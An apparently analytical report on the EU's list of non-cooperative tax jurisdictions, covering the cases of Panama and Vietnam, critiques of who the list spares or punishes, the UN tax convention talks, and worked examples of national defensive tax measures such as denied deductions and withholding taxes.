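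| Jurisdiction | Blacklisted since | Main grounds in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | December 2017 | No automatic exchange, and no commitment to begin it |
| Guam | December 2017 | No automatic exchange |
| US Virgin Islands | March 2018 | No automatic exchange; three harmful tax regimes |
| Vanuatu | March 2019 | Attracts profits without real activity |
| Palau | February 2020 | Has not joined the multilateral tax treaty |
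| Anguilla | October 2022 | Does not properly enforce its substance rules |
| Russia | February 2023 | Harmful regime for international holding companies |
| Turks and Caicos Islands | February 2026 | Does not properly enforce its substance rules |

Vanuatu and Belize both earned a Largely Compliant rating on the same day in April 2026. Belize left the list altogether, but Vanuatu stayed on the blacklist because one good result helps little if a jurisdiction fails another criterion.

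The grey list now has ten members: the British Virgin Islands, Brunei, Eswatini, Greenland, Jordan, Montenegro, Morocco, Panama, Türkiye and Vietnam. The next revision is due in February 2027.

### Panama: six years and two problems

The EU blacklisted Panama in February 2020 because the Global Forum had rated it Partially Compliant. At that time, the EU could blacklist a jurisdiction directly for such a rating.

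The second problem was that Panama taxed only income earned on its own territory, so a company registered there that did all its business abroad paid no tax there, as The Rio Times' *EU Keeps Panama on Tax Haven Blacklist* explains. Suppose a European manufacturer pays 2 million euros a year in license fees to a Panamanian company with no staff. If the manufacturer's own country lets it deduct the fees and Panama exempts them as foreign income, neither country taxes the 2 million.

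The EU accepts exemptions for foreign income as a way to keep two countries from taxing the same income, but it objects when a company can claim one without doing anything in the country that grants it. In May 2021 the Group decided to ask six jurisdictions to change or abolish exemptions it considered harmful. Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Qatar and Uruguay agreed, and all five later reformed their rules. Panama did not agree, and in October 2021 ministers added its exemption as a second ground for keeping it on the blacklist.

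The deadlock lasted until late 2024, when the EU changed how it treated Partially Compliant ratings. It would have been unfair to offer newly rated jurisdictions the grey list while Panama and Anguilla stayed on the blacklist for the same rating, so the Group invited both to promise to request a new review within 18 months (Council of the European Union, *Code of Conduct Group report to the Council*, 2025). Panama sent its promise on 21 January 2025. It stayed on the blacklist because it had not yet dealt with the exemption, but it now had until 17 July 2026 to obtain the review.

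Panama was also pressuring the EU. In October 2024 President José Raúl Mulino threatened to restrict European companies' access to public tenders. According to LatinNews' *Panama remains on EU tax haven list* (2026), he kept the restrictions when the EU left Panama on the blacklist in February 2026. The restrictions did not affect private investment by European companies, according to Newsroom Panama's *The European Union Keeps Panama on its Blacklist of Tax Havens*. The threat probably did not cause the change in the EU's rules, because the Group had been discussing its response to the Global Forum's new review system since June 2024.

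In April 2026 Panama sent the Group a draft law on the exemption. The Group wanted to make sure the final text followed its guidance and expected Panama to adopt the law by 30 June. By 3 June Panama had passed new tax rules, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Panama Aims for Removal From EU Tax Haven List by October* (2026). Finance Minister Felipe Chapman told Bloomberg that the listing had hurt foreign investment and business relations with the EU. He had an obvious interest in explaining the reform that way, but his remark shows how the government justified it.

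By October Panama had reformed the exemption and the Global Forum had granted it a new review, so ministers moved it to the grey list (The Brussels Times, *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms*, 2026). The review had not yet taken place. *Panamá apunta a salir de la lista fiscal de la Unión Europea* (La Prensa, 2026) places it in 2027, and *Panamá sale de la lista negra de paraísos fiscales* (Gómez Villegas, 2026) reports that Panama expects it in the first half of that year.

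The EU's ambassador to Panama, Izabela Matusz, had earlier said that Panama's removal from the blacklist depended on changes to its tax regime and a satisfactory Global Forum rating, according to LatinNews. Panama made the changes but left the blacklist without the rating.

### Vietnam: eight months on the blacklist

Vietnam had cooperated with the EU for years before it got into trouble over exchanging tax information on request. In January 2022 it promised to join the multilateral tax treaty and then to share multinationals' country-by-country reports with all member states. It joined the treaty on time, got an extension for the reports, and signed the agreement needed to share them on 3 January 2025, three days after the extended deadline. EU ministers took it off the grey list on 10 October 2025, according to EY's *EU Ministers revise list of noncooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*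 (2025).

One month later the Global Forum published its first review of Vietnam and rated it Non-Compliant. According to RegFollower's summary of the findings, Vietnam had been very slow to answer other governments' requests and needed better procedures for keeping the information it received confidential. Its tax authority had broad powers to collect information for its own purposes but could not fully use them for foreign partners. Vietnam had only just begun requiring companies to report their beneficial owners and had not yet enforced the rule.

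The rating put Vietnam on the blacklist automatically in February 2026. The two decisions were consistent, because Vietnam's earlier promises concerned treaties and country-by-country reports, and the Global Forum was reviewing something else. But a company that used the list to judge risk would have seen Vietnam go from unlisted to blacklisted in four months.

In December 2025 Vietnam had also promised to correct problems with its country-by-country reporting in time for an OECD report in autumn 2027. That promise could not keep Vietnam off the blacklist, because it needed a better rating on exchange of information on request, or at least the chance to earn one.

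It got the chance within eight months. The Brussels Times reports that Vietnam had carried out reforms, which it does not name, and that the Global Forum had granted the country a new review. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam welcomes EU decision to remove it from tax blacklist* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Pham Thu Hang credited improvements in "its legal framework, policies, and enforcement", which is too general to show whether Vietnam had fixed the delays or the limits on its tax authority's powers. Vietnam's latest rating was still Non-Compliant when it left the blacklist.

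### Why the EU lets jurisdictions leave early

A jurisdiction can leave the blacklist after the Global Forum grants it a new review. Antigua and Barbuda left in October 2024, a month after it was granted one, and Anguilla moved to the grey list in the same way in 2021.

The EU has a good practical reason not to require the new rating before taking a government off the blacklist. Antigua and Barbuda waited 16 months for its result, and the Seychelles waited nearly two years. With such a requirement, a government that had already fixed its laws could spend another two years on the list for reasons outside its control. Governments would have less reason to reform quickly, and the EU would find it hard to answer complaints of unfair treatment.

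A new review also carries more weight than a promise alone, because the Global Forum has to agree to conduct it. In Antigua and Barbuda's case, it agreed after the government had changed the rules. So the EU usually has some evidence of reform before it removes a jurisdiction from the blacklist.

The drawback is that the EU gives up most of its pressure before it knows whether the reforms work. Antigua and Barbuda, Belize and the Seychelles all waited on the grey list for a new review and then passed it. Anguilla waited too, but its rating rose only from Non-Compliant to Partially Compliant in 2023, which the Council of the European Union considered insufficient. By then it was already back on the blacklist because it had failed to enforce its substance rules. Being granted a new review therefore does not guarantee that Panama or Vietnam will pass it.

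The EU can still put Panama or Vietnam back on the blacklist, as it did with the Turks and Caicos Islands, which joined the list in October 2022, left in February 2024 and returned in February 2026. A Non-Compliant rating in the new review would put either country on the blacklist automatically. A Partially Compliant rating might have much milder consequences, because the wording of the 2024 rule doesn't prevent a government from promising yet another review within 18 months.

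The list is therefore better understood as a bargaining tool than as a judgment of which governments cooperate today. The EU tells each government what it wants and by when, gives extra time to those making progress, and takes governments off the blacklist once they have done enough. Governments bargain too. Panama held out for years while five others reformed similar exemptions, and it acted only after the EU had also changed its terms. We cannot tell from the two cases how much of the reform would have happened without the list.

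The EU was stricter about Panama's tax law than about exchange of information on request. It examined the draft and waited for the reform before moving Panama to the grey list. The Group can easily check a law by reading it, but it is much harder to check from Brussels whether Vietnamese officials now answer a foreign tax office's letters on time. The EU took Vietnam off the blacklist before the Global Forum had established whether they do.

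## What counts as non-cooperation, and who is spared

The EU calls the jurisdictions on its blacklist "non-cooperative", a word that can describe four different situations.

| Situation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not a member | The jurisdiction has not joined the body or treaty behind the rule | Palau, which has not joined the multilateral tax treaty |
| Not compliant | It falls short of the standard, for whatever reason | Vietnam, which got a Non-Compliant rating in 2025 |
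| Unable to comply | It lacks the staff, money or systems | Mongolia in 2017, in the view of an OECD official |
| Refusing to comply | It could comply and has chosen not to | Panama, which in 2021 would not promise to change its exemption for foreign income |

A jurisdiction can be in more than one of these situations. Anyone can check whether a government has joined a treaty or passed a review, but finding out why it hasn't is much harder. A finance ministry with six tax inspectors may miss the same deadline as one that is protecting its banks, and both will probably ask the EU for more time.

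The reason a state fails to cooperate matters because a penalty can only change the behavior of a government that has a choice. If Mongolia has no computer system for automatic exchange, higher taxes on payments to Mongolia will not help it build one. Non-members have broken no promise, so members have to justify any pressure on them by the harm that staying outside does. The Global Forum rarely faces this problem now that it has 173 members, but a new compute agreement would face it immediately, since many host states would probably start outside.

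### What the word has meant since 2000

The OECD based its first list on tax systems, so a government could be on it without having refused anything. In June 2000 it named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens because they had little or no tax on financial income and also lacked transparency, did not exchange information, or let companies book profits without any real activity. Six others, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, stayed off the list by promising reforms before it came out. The 35 had about a year to do the same. The OECD then planned to publish a second list, of havens it considered uncooperative, which its members would penalize.

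None of the 35 belonged to the OECD, which dealt separately with its own members' harmful tax regimes. Luxembourg and Switzerland, two members with strong bank secrecy, had abstained from the project. *The EU and the Politics of Blacklisting Tax Havens* (Arel-Bundock, Crasnic and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the Bahamas and others pointed out the contradiction.

In May 2001 the project lost American support. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill objected to telling other countries what their tax rates or tax systems should be, although he still wanted their help in catching American tax evaders. By the end of the year the OECD had dropped the test of real activity and was asking havens only to promise transparency and exchange of information. It had also agreed that its members would not penalize uncooperative havens any sooner than they penalized each other. Non-cooperation now meant refusing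 to make those promises, and the OECD's second list, published in April 2002, had only seven names.

Many governments that promised to exchange tax information signed few agreements to do so. In 2009, when the G20 countries met in London, the OECD counted agreements instead, sorting jurisdictions into those that had signed at least twelve, those that had promised to follow the standard but had signed fewer, and those that had promised nothing. Only Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay were in the last group, and all four made the promise within five days.

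Lips and Cobham (2017), in *Paradise lost*, call the test so weak that the list was empty within days, but they credit the G20 with using a test that outsiders could check. The test required agreements with any twelve partners, so financial centers could sign with each other, as Monaco did with Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. A jurisdiction could pass without an agreement with the country whose residents kept their money there. The Global Forum's peer reviews, which began the year after the list, were a large improvement because they examined whether information reached the tax office that had asked for it.

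For its 2017 list, the EU again accepted promises of reform, but added deadlines and checks. It also brought back the test of real economic activity, which the OECD had dropped in 2001. Asking for a promise helps the EU tell governments that are slow to reform from those that refuse. This works less well for governments that are unable to comply, because they may promise in good faith, miss the deadline, and be blacklisted alongside governments that never meant to reform.

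### The United States

The United States has the means to adopt the Common Reporting Standard but has not. Its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, makes foreign banks report the accounts of Americans. A bank that refuses loses 30 percent of certain payments from the United States, and few banks can do without dollars. The United States sends much less information in return. Lips and Cobham point out that the Obama administration proposed more equal exchange four years in a row and that Congress turned it down.

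If the dentist put her deposit in the name of a Delaware company, her tax office could still ask the American authorities about her, but it would probably not receive the yearly data that might make it suspicious.

The EU's rules initially let the United States stay off its tax blacklist. Until June 2019, a jurisdiction had to meet only two of the three transparency criteria, as EUbusiness explains. According to Lips and Cobham, the United States met the two that did not concern automatic exchange of information. They thought the EU had deliberately worded the rule to keep the country off the list. That is possible, but the rule applied to every jurisdiction, so its wording alone does not prove it.

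Members of the European Parliament asked Valère Moutarlier, then the Commission's head of direct taxation, why the United States was not on the blacklist. He replied that the June 2019 deadline "must be respected", according to International Adviser's *EU puts US on the clock for tax blacklist*. The deadline passed more than seven years ago, but the United States is on neither the blacklist nor the grey list.

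American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands are on the EU blacklist, partly because they do not exchange data automatically. The United States has not joined the automatic exchange system either. The US Treasury writes to the Code of Conduct Group on the territories' behalf. It sent three letters in December 2024, according to the Council of the European Union (2025), and another a year later. The Council reports that the Group accepted the Treasury's explanations about the multilateral tax treaty but wanted more work on automatic exchange.

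The OECD's later criteria for its own list spared the United States more simply. According to the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that Cobham runs, a jurisdiction could fail the test on automatic exchange only if it had committed to the Common Reporting Standard and then not followed through. The United States had never committed to the standard, so it could not fail.

### EU members

The EU list covers only jurisdictions outside the EU, so no member can appear on it. When Lips and Cobham applied the criteria to members, they found that six should be listed: Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, then still a member. Their finding rests partly on their own judgment, because the EU assesses harmful tax regimes using information that only the Code of Conduct Group receives.

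The EU defends leaving its own members off its tax blacklist by saying that the criteria reflect standards "that Member States comply with themselves", according to an explanation on EUbusiness. An official from one member state told Arel-Bundock and colleagues that no member would be on the list "by definition", since all of them had adopted the standards it uses. This defense is reasonable for exchange of information, although Cyprus and Luxembourg both failed Global Forum reviews. It is weaker for profit shifting, because a country can adopt every OECD minimum standard and still attract profits that companies earned elsewhere.

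The EU does examine its members' tax regimes in other ways. Members report new tax breaks to the Code of Conduct Group. In the round it discussed in early 2026, the group received seven and decided that four did not need an assessment. The European Commission has also used the EU's state aid rules, which restrict subsidies to companies, to make Ireland recover 13 billion euros in unpaid tax from Apple. That penalty was severe, but it concerned one company and did not give other governments a reason to penalize payments to Ireland in general, as a listing would have.

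### Türkiye

Türkiye is on the grey list because it exchanges data automatically with only 26 of the 27 EU members. In February 2021, ministers asked it to commit to starting exchanges with the remaining six by the end of June. That May, according to the Council of the European Union, Türkiye promised to start with every member with which it had diplomatic relations. By October 2022 only one member was left. The Council does not name it, but it is almost certainly Cyprus, which Türkiye does not recognize.

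This is a narrow refusal. Türkiye evidently has the systems, since it sends data to everyone else, and it worded its promise to exclude the one member it did not want to deal with. By the Council's own test, a government that declines to make the required commitment belongs on the blacklist, but ministers have kept renewing the request instead. International Tax Review's *Nine countries risk being added to EU blacklist* reported criticism of the EU for giving Türkiye more time.

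Leniency toward Türkiye can be defended because it cooperates far more than Guam, which exchanges nothing automatically, and because a blacklisting would penalize companies for a diplomatic dispute that tax officials cannot settle. But the EU also has much more to lose from a quarrel with Türkiye than from one with a small island, and this has very likely made it more patient.

### Poor states

The first EU blacklist included Mongolia and Namibia. An OECD official told Arel-Bundock and colleagues that the EU had made "a mistake" in expecting such countries to exchange bank account data automatically under threat of listing. To do so, a country needs banks that can identify their foreign clients, a secure computer system and people to run it. Under the Common Reporting Standard, it also generally has to send data before it can receive any. Lips and Cobham observe that poor countries might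 gain the most from data on their residents' foreign accounts, yet the EU could list them for lacking the equipment to take part.

Part of the problem was how the EU chose which jurisdictions to screen. The Commission selected 92 by looking first at economic ties with the EU, financial activity and political stability, and then at tax risks. Some of them hid very little money. Fowler writes in *Geopolitics trumps EU tax haven blacklist* that Namibia had none of the features of a tax haven.

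A country can also escape listing if it is not screened. Gabon was on neither EU list in October 2026 despite its Non-Compliant rating, presumably because the EU does not screen it. Vietnam, with the same rating, had gone straight onto the blacklist.

Gabon also shows that poverty does not explain every failure. Supervising banks takes money and trained inspectors, but completing the steps to bring into force a treaty the government signed in 2014 takes mostly a political decision. A reviewer who wants to separate inability from refusal can therefore learn something from whether the obligations a government has neglected require much money or trained staff.

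States that receive few requests are harder to judge. A tax authority that gets three requests in three years has little reason to train a team to answer them, and if one is lost, a third go unanswered. As Tanzania's pass showed, the Global Forum does not treat a lack of requests as non-cooperation, which seems right.

The EU has become more careful since 2017. In 2026 the Code of Conduct Group decided to tell Morocco that the criterion on automatic exchange now applied to it, after the Global Forum had identified the country as relevant. The Commission also offers technical help to jurisdictions that want to improve their tax systems, according to its *EU updates list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions* (2025). Neither the notice nor the technical help would benefit a government if the EU automatically blacklisted it for a Non-Compliant rating before it had time to use them.

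### Do the lists punish the weak?

When the first EU blacklist came out in December 2017, the Tax Justice Network said it included "only the economically weak and politically unconnected". This was an exaggeration, since South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were on it. Both left within seven weeks, but so did Mongolia and Tunisia, while Namibia stayed on it for eleven months.

Lips and Cobham worked out in advance which jurisdictions the EU should blacklist. They found that 60 non-EU jurisdictions failed the criteria and that 41 of these should be listed. They excused most of the poorer countries that failed only the criteria based on OECD standards, because those countries had had no effective voice in writing those standards. The EU blacklisted only 17 jurisdictions but put another 47 on its grey list, so it found problems in 64, slightly more than Lips and Cobham did. It blacklisted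 fewer than they recommended mostly because it was willing to accept promises.

Lips and Cobham found that jurisdictions that failed the OECD-based criteria tended to have small economies, but income per person made no difference. They allow that this could be good news, if the OECD and the G20 had already persuaded the large financial centers to comply. It could also mean that developing countries had been shut out of the OECD's projects. Each explanation is probably true of some countries, but neither explains the United States.

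Some jurisdictions also appeared to have political protection. According to leaks that Lips and Cobham cite, the United Kingdom blocked warning letters to 12 of 53 jurisdictions. It dropped its opposition only when newspapers were about to publish the Paradise Papers, a large leak of documents on offshore finance.

The complaint about poor states is much weaker now than it was then. Of the eight jurisdictions on the blacklist, seven are islands or island territories with small populations, and five of those belong to the United States or the United Kingdom. The eighth is Russia, which is not weak but has had few allies in the EU since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Vanuatu is poor, but the EU lists it for attracting profits without real activity. The complaint about who is missing from the list is as strong as ever. Arel-Bundock and colleagues cite an estimate by Cobham and others that European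 countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, cause nearly 44 percent of the world's tax losses, while lower-income countries cause 2 percent. Even if campaigners' estimates are far off, a list that leaves out every EU member misses a large part of the problem.

Arel-Bundock and colleagues interviewed EU, OECD and national officials and campaigners to find out what the EU's tax blacklist was for. They concluded that the EU had designed it less to make tax havens comply than to keep tax avoidance on the political agenda, strengthen the Commission's position and influence public opinion. One EU official told them that if business found better terms abroad, "we can make the outside less sweet". They quote only about seven people, and one official's remark doesn't establish EU policy, but it fits the critics' suspicion that the EU is partly protecting its own members from competition.

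Some campaigners interviewed still valued the list because the EU had looked beyond secrecy to harmful tax regimes, which pushed the OECD to do more. The EU's Code of Conduct Group now publishes the letters it receives from governments and the details of the schemes it objects to, so a small jurisdiction can at least see how other governments answered the EU.

The researchers also tested whether the threat of listing might move voters in a rich financial center. In February 2022 they asked 1,200 people in Switzerland whether the government should end its remaining tax benefits for international businesses to avoid the EU blacklist. Everyone first read that politicians and activists wanted Switzerland on the list. Telling some of them that a listing would hurt the country's reputation raised support by 0.79 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and telling others that it would expose multinationals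 to sanctions raised it by 0.71 points. The researchers call both effects modest, and the experiment measured only what stating a consequence adds to the threat. Still, if Swiss voters respond at all, the EU loses some useful pressure by sparing countries like theirs.

### Who should write the rules

Developing countries object to the EU's choice of countries to blacklist and also to who wrote the standards. The OECD can reply that all 173 members of the Global Forum take part on an equal footing and that the Forum has given rich members failing ratings too. This is a good answer about the reviews, but a less convincing one about the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD and the G20 designed before most developing countries had any chance to influence it.

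Many developing countries, led by African governments, want the United Nations to set the rules. Governments are negotiating a UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on preventing and resolving disputes. They are now in Nairobi for the sixth of nine planned sessions, which runs until 10 December 2026. The last three sessions will be held in 2027 before the text goes to the UN General Assembly that September, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026).

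Negotiators are now drafting the UN tax convention line by line. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) describes the August round in New York as a procedural gain for African governments that settled neither who may tax what nor how much authority the OECD should keep. A revised draft followed on 16 November. The Center for Economic and Social Rights, a campaign group, says in *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* that the draft meets some of the African governments' demands but leaves several of the most important questions open.

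A UN convention would give the governments under review a share in writing the standard, but it might not change who escapes it. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025, and the EU could keep its own list alongside a UN treaty. But the EU would find it harder to blacklist a country for failing an OECD standard if most of the world had agreed on a different one.

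## What listing costs

When EU ministers put Anguilla on the blacklist, the harm comes from defensive measures, which are taxes or other disadvantages that a government attaches to dealings with a listed jurisdiction. Anguilla's government owes the EU nothing for being listed.

A government can penalize the listed state directly, for example by steering development money away from it. It can also penalize companies that do business there, for example by taxing their payments more heavily. Or it can penalize banks and other intermediaries and rely on them to press their clients, or their own governments, to change.

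Nearly all the EU's measures fall on companies, mostly ones in the EU. If a Dutch manufacturer pays extra tax on a royalty to Anguilla, the money goes to the Dutch treasury. Leaving aside any effect on share prices and capital flows, Anguilla loses only if the manufacturer then takes its business elsewhere. So the pressure on Anguilla's government depends on how much tax the listing adds and how easily companies can avoid paying it.

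### Funds, disclosure and publicity

The measure that comes closest to penalizing the listed state is a restriction on EU funding. The EU's Financial Regulation, the law on how it spends its budget, bars development banks and other partners from new EU-backed operations with companies established in a blacklisted jurisdiction, unless the project is physically located there. An EU-backed fund could therefore pay for a solar farm in Vanuatu, but it could not invest in Kenyan solar farms through a Vanuatu holding company, so Vanuatu would lose the fees for managing that money.

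Ministers have also invited EU institutions and member states to consider the blacklist in foreign policy, economic relations and development cooperation, according to the Council of the EU's *Further coordination of defensive measures in the tax area* (2019). Each government decides whether and how to do so.

Another measure is mandatory disclosure. Under DAC6, a 2018 EU directive, tax lawyers, accountants, banks and other advisers must report certain cross-border arrangements to the tax authorities. Some types must be reported only if saving tax was one of the main benefits, but that condition does not apply to deductible payments to an affiliate in a blacklisted jurisdiction, according to *Turks and Caicos Islands and Vietnam added to EU list* (2026), a note by the Luxembourg law firm Arendt. A report helps the tax authorities decide what to examine, but it adds no tax and does not make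 the arrangement illegal.

Tax offices are also supposed to scrutinize companies that deal with listed jurisdictions more closely. The Council of the EU reports that 20 member states are more likely to audit these companies and 18 monitor certain transactions more closely. Belgian companies, for instance, must report payments to listed jurisdictions once they exceed 100,000 euros a year. Cyprus is the only member state with neither extra audits nor extra monitoring.

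Finally, the EU makes multinationals with yearly revenue above 750 million euros publish where they earn their profits and pay their taxes. They must give separate figures for each member state, each blacklisted jurisdiction and each jurisdiction that has been on the grey list for two years, but they may combine all other countries into a single total. For example, a group that books 300 million euros of profit in Anguilla and has two employees there must publish both figures for as long as Anguilla is listed. The rule covers financial years that began on or after 22 June 2024, so most companies' first reports are due by the end of 2026.

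### Four tax measures

In December 2019 ministers endorsed guidance that every member state should apply at least one of four tax measures to blacklisted jurisdictions from 2021. Simmons & Simmons' *EU black list* notes that this is a recommendation and does not formally bind member states. The Council of the EU counted how many member states were using each measure in September 2025.

| Measure | How it works | Member states |
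|---|---|---|
| No deduction | A company cannot subtract interest, royalties or fees paid to a listed jurisdiction from its taxable profit | 17 |
| Taxing the parent | A parent company pays tax on the income of its subsidiary there as if it were its own | 17 |
| Withholding tax | The company making a payment holds back part of it and gives that part to its own tax office | 15 |
| No dividend exemption | A parent company pays tax on dividends from its subsidiary there that would normally be tax-free | 13 |

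All 27 member states have at least one of these measures. Nine have only one, while France, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain have all four.

The measures are supposed to treat listed jurisdictions worse than unlisted ones. According to a 2019 draft of the guidance, they would deter nothing if the tax were the same either way. This matters most for the measure that taxes a parent company on its subsidiary's income, because EU law already requires every member state to do this in some cases. A country that chooses this measure must therefore make its rules harsher for listed jurisdictions. Finland, for example, normally exempts subsidiaries with real economic activity, but not those in listed jurisdictions.

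### A royalty of 10 million euros

Suppose a manufacturer in an EU country makes a profit of 40 million euros and pays a royalty of 10 million euros to an affiliate in Anguilla that owns its trademark. The manufacturer's country taxes corporate profits at 25 percent, Anguilla does not tax the affiliate, and no other tax applies to the royalty. The affiliate is a sister company, so the rules on parents and dividends do not apply to the manufacturer.

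The manufacturer would pay 10 million euros in tax without the royalty. The royalty reduces its taxable profit to 30 million and its tax to 7.5 million, so the group saves 2.5 million.

If the country denies the deduction, the manufacturer must calculate its tax as if it had never paid the royalty. Its taxable profit returns to 40 million and its tax to 10 million. The affiliate still receives the full 10 million royalty, but the group no longer saves any tax.

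Under a withholding tax, the manufacturer keeps its deduction and still pays 7.5 million in corporate tax. But it must also hold back part of the royalty for the tax office. At an assumed rate of 15 percent, it holds back 1.5 million and sends the affiliate 8.5 million.

| Treatment of the royalty | Corporate tax | Tax withheld | Total tax | Saved by paying the royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive measure | €7.5m | €0 | €7.5m | €2.5m |
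| Deduction denied | €10m | €0 | €10m | €0 |
| 15% withheld | €7.5m | €1.5m | €9m | €1m |
| 25% withheld | €7.5m | €2.5m | €10m | €0 |
| Deduction denied and 25% withheld | €10m | €2.5m | €12.5m | −€2.5m |

With a withholding tax alone, the group saves the royalty multiplied by the difference between the corporate tax rate and the withholding rate, so profit shifting is less rewarding but still worthwhile if the withholding rate is lower. Denying the deduction removes the whole saving, whatever the corporate rate is. To make the group worse off than if it had never paid the royalty, a government has to withhold more than the corporate rate or combine the two measures.

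The measures also differ when the manufacturer makes no profit. If it only breaks even before paying the royalty, denying the deduction costs it nothing that year, although it gives up a tax loss that it could have used later. A 15 percent withholding tax still costs 1.5 million immediately.

### Luxembourg, Germany and the Netherlands

Luxembourg uses only one of the four measures. Since 2021 it has denied deductions for interest and royalties owed to related companies in blacklisted jurisdictions, as Elvinger Hoss' *Guidance on defensive tax measures against the EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2022) explains. The rule does not cover service fees, although the EU guidance mentions them. Arendt says that a company keeps its deduction if it has valid business reasons for the payment that reflect economic reality, and that Luxembourg has no special withholding tax on payments to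 listed jurisdictions. Luxembourg's corporate taxes come to about 24 percent, so a manufacturer there that could not justify the royalty would pay about 2.4 million euros more.

Germany has all four measures in a single act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Abwehr von Steuervermeidung und unfairem Steuerwettbewerb* (2021), which applies even where it conflicts with a tax treaty. But the act normally still allows a deduction for a payment if Germany already taxes the recipient on it. The withholding rate is 15 percent, plus a surcharge of 5.5 percent of the tax, so a German manufacturer would withhold about 1.58 million euros of the royalty. If it had promised the affiliate 10 million after tax, it would have to pay the tax on top. KPMG (2024) puts the rate in that case at 17.82 percent of the net payment, plus the surcharge, which comes to about 1.88 million euros.

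German corporate taxes are roughly 30 percent, so deducting the royalty saves about 3 million euros. After the tax withheld from the royalty, the group is still about 1.4 million euros ahead. The listing may not be the reason for the withholding, because Germany's ordinary tax law already takes 15 percent of royalties for rights used in a German business. The special act matters more for interest and service fees, which Germany would often not tax otherwise. According to Pappelbaum (2026), in *Anwendung des Steueroasen-Abwehrgesetzes*, the finance ministry removed insurance premiums from the withholding tax in April 2026, so companies could lose the deduction for them instead.

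Germany also acts slowly. After the EU lists a jurisdiction, the German government must add it to a national regulation. Withholding starts the following January, the dividend exemption ends two years after that, and the ban on deductions begins a year later. If Germany adds the Turks and Caicos Islands in 2026, German companies will keep their deductions for payments there until 2030. Vietnam left the blacklist after eight months, before any German measure could begin. In Romania, by contrast, the ban on deductions applies from the date of listing.

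Germany lifts its measures much faster than it imposes them. The measures end retroactively, from 1 January of the year in which a jurisdiction stops being non-cooperative. Panama left the blacklist in October, so German companies should be free of the measures for the whole of 2026.

The Netherlands combines a withholding tax with stricter rules on taxing parent companies. The Council of the EU lists the withholding rate as 25 percent for interest and royalties and, since 2024, 25.8 percent for dividends. The 25 percent figure is probably out of date, because Dutch law ties the tax to the top corporate rate, which is now 25.8 percent. At that rate, the withholding tax would cancel the whole tax benefit of the royalty.

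But the Dutch withholding tax also covers jurisdictions with a corporate tax rate below 9 percent, whether or not the EU has listed them. A Dutch manufacturer would therefore pay the same tax on its royalty if Anguilla left the blacklist. The tax protects the Dutch treasury, but it gives Anguilla's government no reason to enforce its substance rules, as the EU wants. Listing changes the Dutch tax only for jurisdictions with higher corporate tax rates, such as Panama or Vietnam.

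For this royalty, the number of measures a country has is a poor guide to how strict it is. Luxembourg's single measure can remove the whole benefit, while Germany's four leave almost half of it.

### Efforts to coordinate

The differences are even larger across the whole EU. A French company might have to withhold 75 percent of the royalty, because France applies that rate to certain payments to places listed, like Anguilla, for attracting profits without real activity. A company in Cyprus would withhold 10 percent. Austria, Czechia, Finland, Malta and Poland neither deny deductions nor withhold tax because of a listing, although they may still tax the payment under their ordinary rules.

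Countries also allow different exceptions. Italy lets a company keep the deduction if it proves that the transaction took place and made economic sense. Croatia does not apply its withholding tax if it has a tax treaty with the listed jurisdiction. Such exceptions spare genuine trade, which seems fair to the companies, but they also reduce the business that a listed jurisdiction loses.

These differences are possible because the guidance lets each member state design its own measures. Every member state must agree to an EU tax law, so a single government could block a common set of penalties.

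Coordination has so far consisted mainly of exchanging information. The Code of Conduct Group published overviews of national measures in 2021 and 2023 and sent every member state a monitoring questionnaire in 2025. It also discussed the effects of the list and the penalties, but the Council of the EU reports no results from that discussion. In October 2025 the European Commission described closer coordination as work in progress. In June 2026 ministers encouraged the Group to keep evaluating whether the measures work, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress achieved by the Code of Conduct (Business Taxation) Group* (2026). The Group's report that month described no new step.

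But national laws have become stricter. In April 2024, Ireland introduced withholding taxes on payments to affiliates in listed jurisdictions, at 20 percent for interest and royalties and 25 percent for dividends. Hungary began denying some deductions the same year. Cyprus tightened its rules in April 2025 and may now seek to renegotiate a tax treaty if the other party stays on the blacklist for three years.

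### Ways around the measures

Critics object that uneven measures encourage companies to send the money through another member state. Suppose the Dutch manufacturer pays its 10 million euros to an affiliate in Malta, which keeps 100,000 and passes the rest to Anguilla. EU law generally forbids withholding tax on royalties between affiliated companies in different member states, so the Netherlands would withhold nothing from the payment to Malta. Malta's only tax measure against listed jurisdictions concerns dividends that Maltese companies receive, so it would not apply to the payment to Anguilla.

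Governments can challenge such a detour. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states must refuse these exemptions when a company uses an intermediate affiliate abusively. Dutch law has a rule against artificial arrangements of this kind, and Cyprus's 2025 amendments include a rule against circumvention. Spain's ban on deductions also covers indirect dealings with listed jurisdictions, and Germany taxes some dividends that reach a company through an affiliate elsewhere. But the tax office has to discover the arrangement and show it is artificial, which is harder if the Maltese company has staff and other business.

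The company could also move the trademark from Anguilla to the Cayman Islands, which has no corporate income tax either but is not on the blacklist. Any measure that depends only on the EU list would then stop applying, even if all 27 member states imposed identical penalties. The Cayman Islands must require real activity from companies that book profits there, so the move might bring some jobs, which the EU would count as a partial success.

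The objection is right about the incentives, but the size of the problem is unclear. Rerouting costs money and carries legal risk, so some companies will probably give up the arrangement instead. The least strict member state limits how much a well-advised company will pay, but the other states' measures still have some effect.

### How FATCA put pressure on banks

The United States took a different approach. Its Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) imposes a 30 percent withholding tax on certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends, to foreign banks that do not report their American clients.

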